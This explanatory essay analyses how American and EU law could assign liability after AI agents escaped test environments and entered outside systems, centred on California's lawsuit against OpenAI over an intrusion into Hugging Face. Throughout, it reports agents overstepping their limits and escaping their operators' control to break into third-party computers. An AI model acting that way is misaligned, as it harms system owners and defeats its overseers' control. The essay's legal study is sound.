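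Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks the first company whose agents escaped could use this defence by claiming not to have known that it was possible, but that after several incidents no company can. He has a point, though knowing that some test will go wrong is different from knowing about a particular break-in. If one test in 1,000 ends with an agent entering an outside system, a company that runs 3,000 independent tests has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one intrusion (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Most lawyers would call the company reckless if it ran the tests knowing this, even if it didn't know when an intrusion would occur or whose computers the agents would enter.

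Mondaq suggests that the Act already covers recklessness, because one provision punishes a person who recklessly causes damage. But that provision applies only to someone who intentionally entered the computer without authority, so it doesn't cover unauthorised entry that nobody intended. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they too must show a violation, and Congress specifically excluded claims for negligently designed software.

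Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the Act to people who operate AI agents. A new offence would have to specify how careless an operator must be to be guilty. If it covered every unauthorised entry, a small firm could be guilty of a crime because of an agent it had bought in good faith. An offence of recklessly running an agent that enters someone else's system would better match people's concerns about the July attack.

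### Suing without proving intent

California avoids the problem by not accusing anyone of intending to hack. Its first claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that interfere with the rights of the community, such as polluting a river. Its second is unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, something a business can do without meaning to.

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper supervision, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that the company warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring customers that its safeguards were sound. OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented. A spokesman complained that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, but that reply partly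 helps the state, because a problem every lab knows about is hard to call unforeseeable.

Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer may be liable even if nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events. American courts apply this requirement inconsistently, and *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* proposes that they relax it for injuries caused by autonomous agents. Courts would use broad rules favouring claimants to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, and would look closely at the facts only when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether this caused the injury. The article's reason is that developers chose to make opaque and unpredictable systems. That is only partly fair, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that people can fully understand. A stronger reason is that the developer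 decides where and how to run the system.

The article is about personal injury, whereas the 2026 incidents mostly caused people to lose money and time. American negligence law protects people much less against purely financial losses than against physical injury. In 2019, for instance, California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost because of a huge gas leak. Companies that spend money checking whether an AI agent has entered their systems could also struggle to recover it, so a lawsuit by the state may be the only practical way to hold the developer responsible for such costs.

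LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some precedent. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit", according to the ABC News report *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

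California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × 2,500 = $400,000

That would be a negligible cost for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a business misled, and the same formula would give $5 billion for a million customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it is suing over, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order to change how the company tests its models might matter more than any of these sums.

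### Making the owner pay

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner did not intend what the tiger did but is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. The common law is stricter, and someone who keeps a tiger usually has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked. This is strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent.

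The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how many risky tests a company runs. Suppose each test has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage to outsiders, and that a better test environment would cost $2 million and halve the chance. The improvement would prevent only $500,000 of damage on average, so a court might well find the company not negligent for going without it. Outsiders would then bear an average loss of $1 million per test. Under strict liability the company would bear that loss and have a reason to cancel every test worth less than $1 million to it.

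Strict liability removes the need to prove intention, but a claimant still has to find the responsible company and prove a loss, and the company must be able to pay. In the 2026 incidents, the developer also owned and operated the agents, so responsibility was fairly simple to assign once somebody had traced them. If a shop downloads a free model and the resulting agent causes damage, liability would have to fall on either a developer who has no control over the agent or an owner who may have little money.

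The EU is extending strict liability to software through a revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries had until 9 December 2026 to write into national law. Under the directive, only individuals can claim for damage from defective software without proving fault, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

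### Finding out which agent did it

No form of liability works unless someone can connect the damage to an owner. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties every action by an AI system to a person or company behind it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with stable goals, so that the law can influence the agents' own behaviour. Thick identification is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge, and run on several models at once.

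The July attack suggests that thin identification is the more urgent need. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible on 21 July. Until then, nobody outside the two companies could know whom to hold liable. OpenAI ran all 700 participants, so who should pay did not depend on whether they were 700 agents or one.

The article proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. The agents running an A-corp would want to keep agents with different goals from controlling its resources, and the article predicts that this would produce stable groups that respond to legal penalties. The theory depends on agents caring about resources roughly as companies do. Shareholders normally lose no more than they have invested, so if A-corps gave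 their owners the same protection, an owner could put a dangerous agent into one with very little money, leaving little to compensate victims. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring insurance.

### Audits, fines and promises

Liability usually begins after someone has suffered harm. An auditor can examine a developer before any harm occurs, without having to prove intent. Illinois's SB 315 takes this approach, and some members of Congress want independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. An audit before July might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Auditors are also good at checking allegations like California's, that the company broke its own internal policies. But audits do not compensate anyone who is harmed, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

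Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent breaches. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

These powers would not clearly have covered the July attack, which took place a few weeks before they began. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI has said that the attack mainly involved an internal research model. Legislators seem to have assumed that the danger begins when customers get access. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has a similar gap. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a plain loss of control counts only if it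 kills or injures someone.

The White House accord that major AI companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and external auditors. It is nonbinding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so neither the government nor a victim can enforce it directly. But if a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, a state could accuse it of deceiving them, much as California now accuses OpenAI over its earlier safety promises. That risk gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

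### A missing law or a missing prosecutor

The common claim that the law has not caught up with AI can mean either that the law has a gap or that it is not being enforced. If nobody would be liable even with every fact of a case proven, the law has a gap. If somebody would be liable but no one discovers the conduct or brings a case, the problem is enforcement, and a new prohibition will not help much.

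American law has a gap where separate programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Even with full access to the programs and the owners' correspondence, a claim would fail because there would be no agreement to find. Judges knew that the same gap existed for human sellers, but left it open because they could not think of a workable court order. Harrington's proposal suggests that legislators could now close it for software. The RealPage case probably never fell within the gap, because landlords had knowingly pooled their data. Renters needed lawyers and several years of litigation more than a new offence, although New York's law would make the next case shorter.

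In the agent incidents, civil law looks more adequate than criminal law. Criminal hacking law probably has a gap for a company that was reckless but did not intend any intrusion. Patel's remarks about resources suggest that the FBI might not make these companies a priority even if Congress closed that gap. Under civil law, carelessness and misleading assurances can already make a company liable. But victims and the public may not find out about an incident. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know until Anthropic told them, and the public did not know about most of OpenAI's losses of control. Requiring companies to notify victims and a regulator promptly of every unauthorised entry, even when nobody was hurt, would probably achieve more than a new definition of intent.

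Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says that a new technology does not put "the people behind it" above the law. His lawsuit will test whether a court agrees when those people did not intend the harm. If the judge accepts all the state's facts and still dismisses the case, the dismissal will show a gap in the law. A settlement without findings, like those in the RealPage cases, would change how one company tests its models but leave the legal question unresolved.
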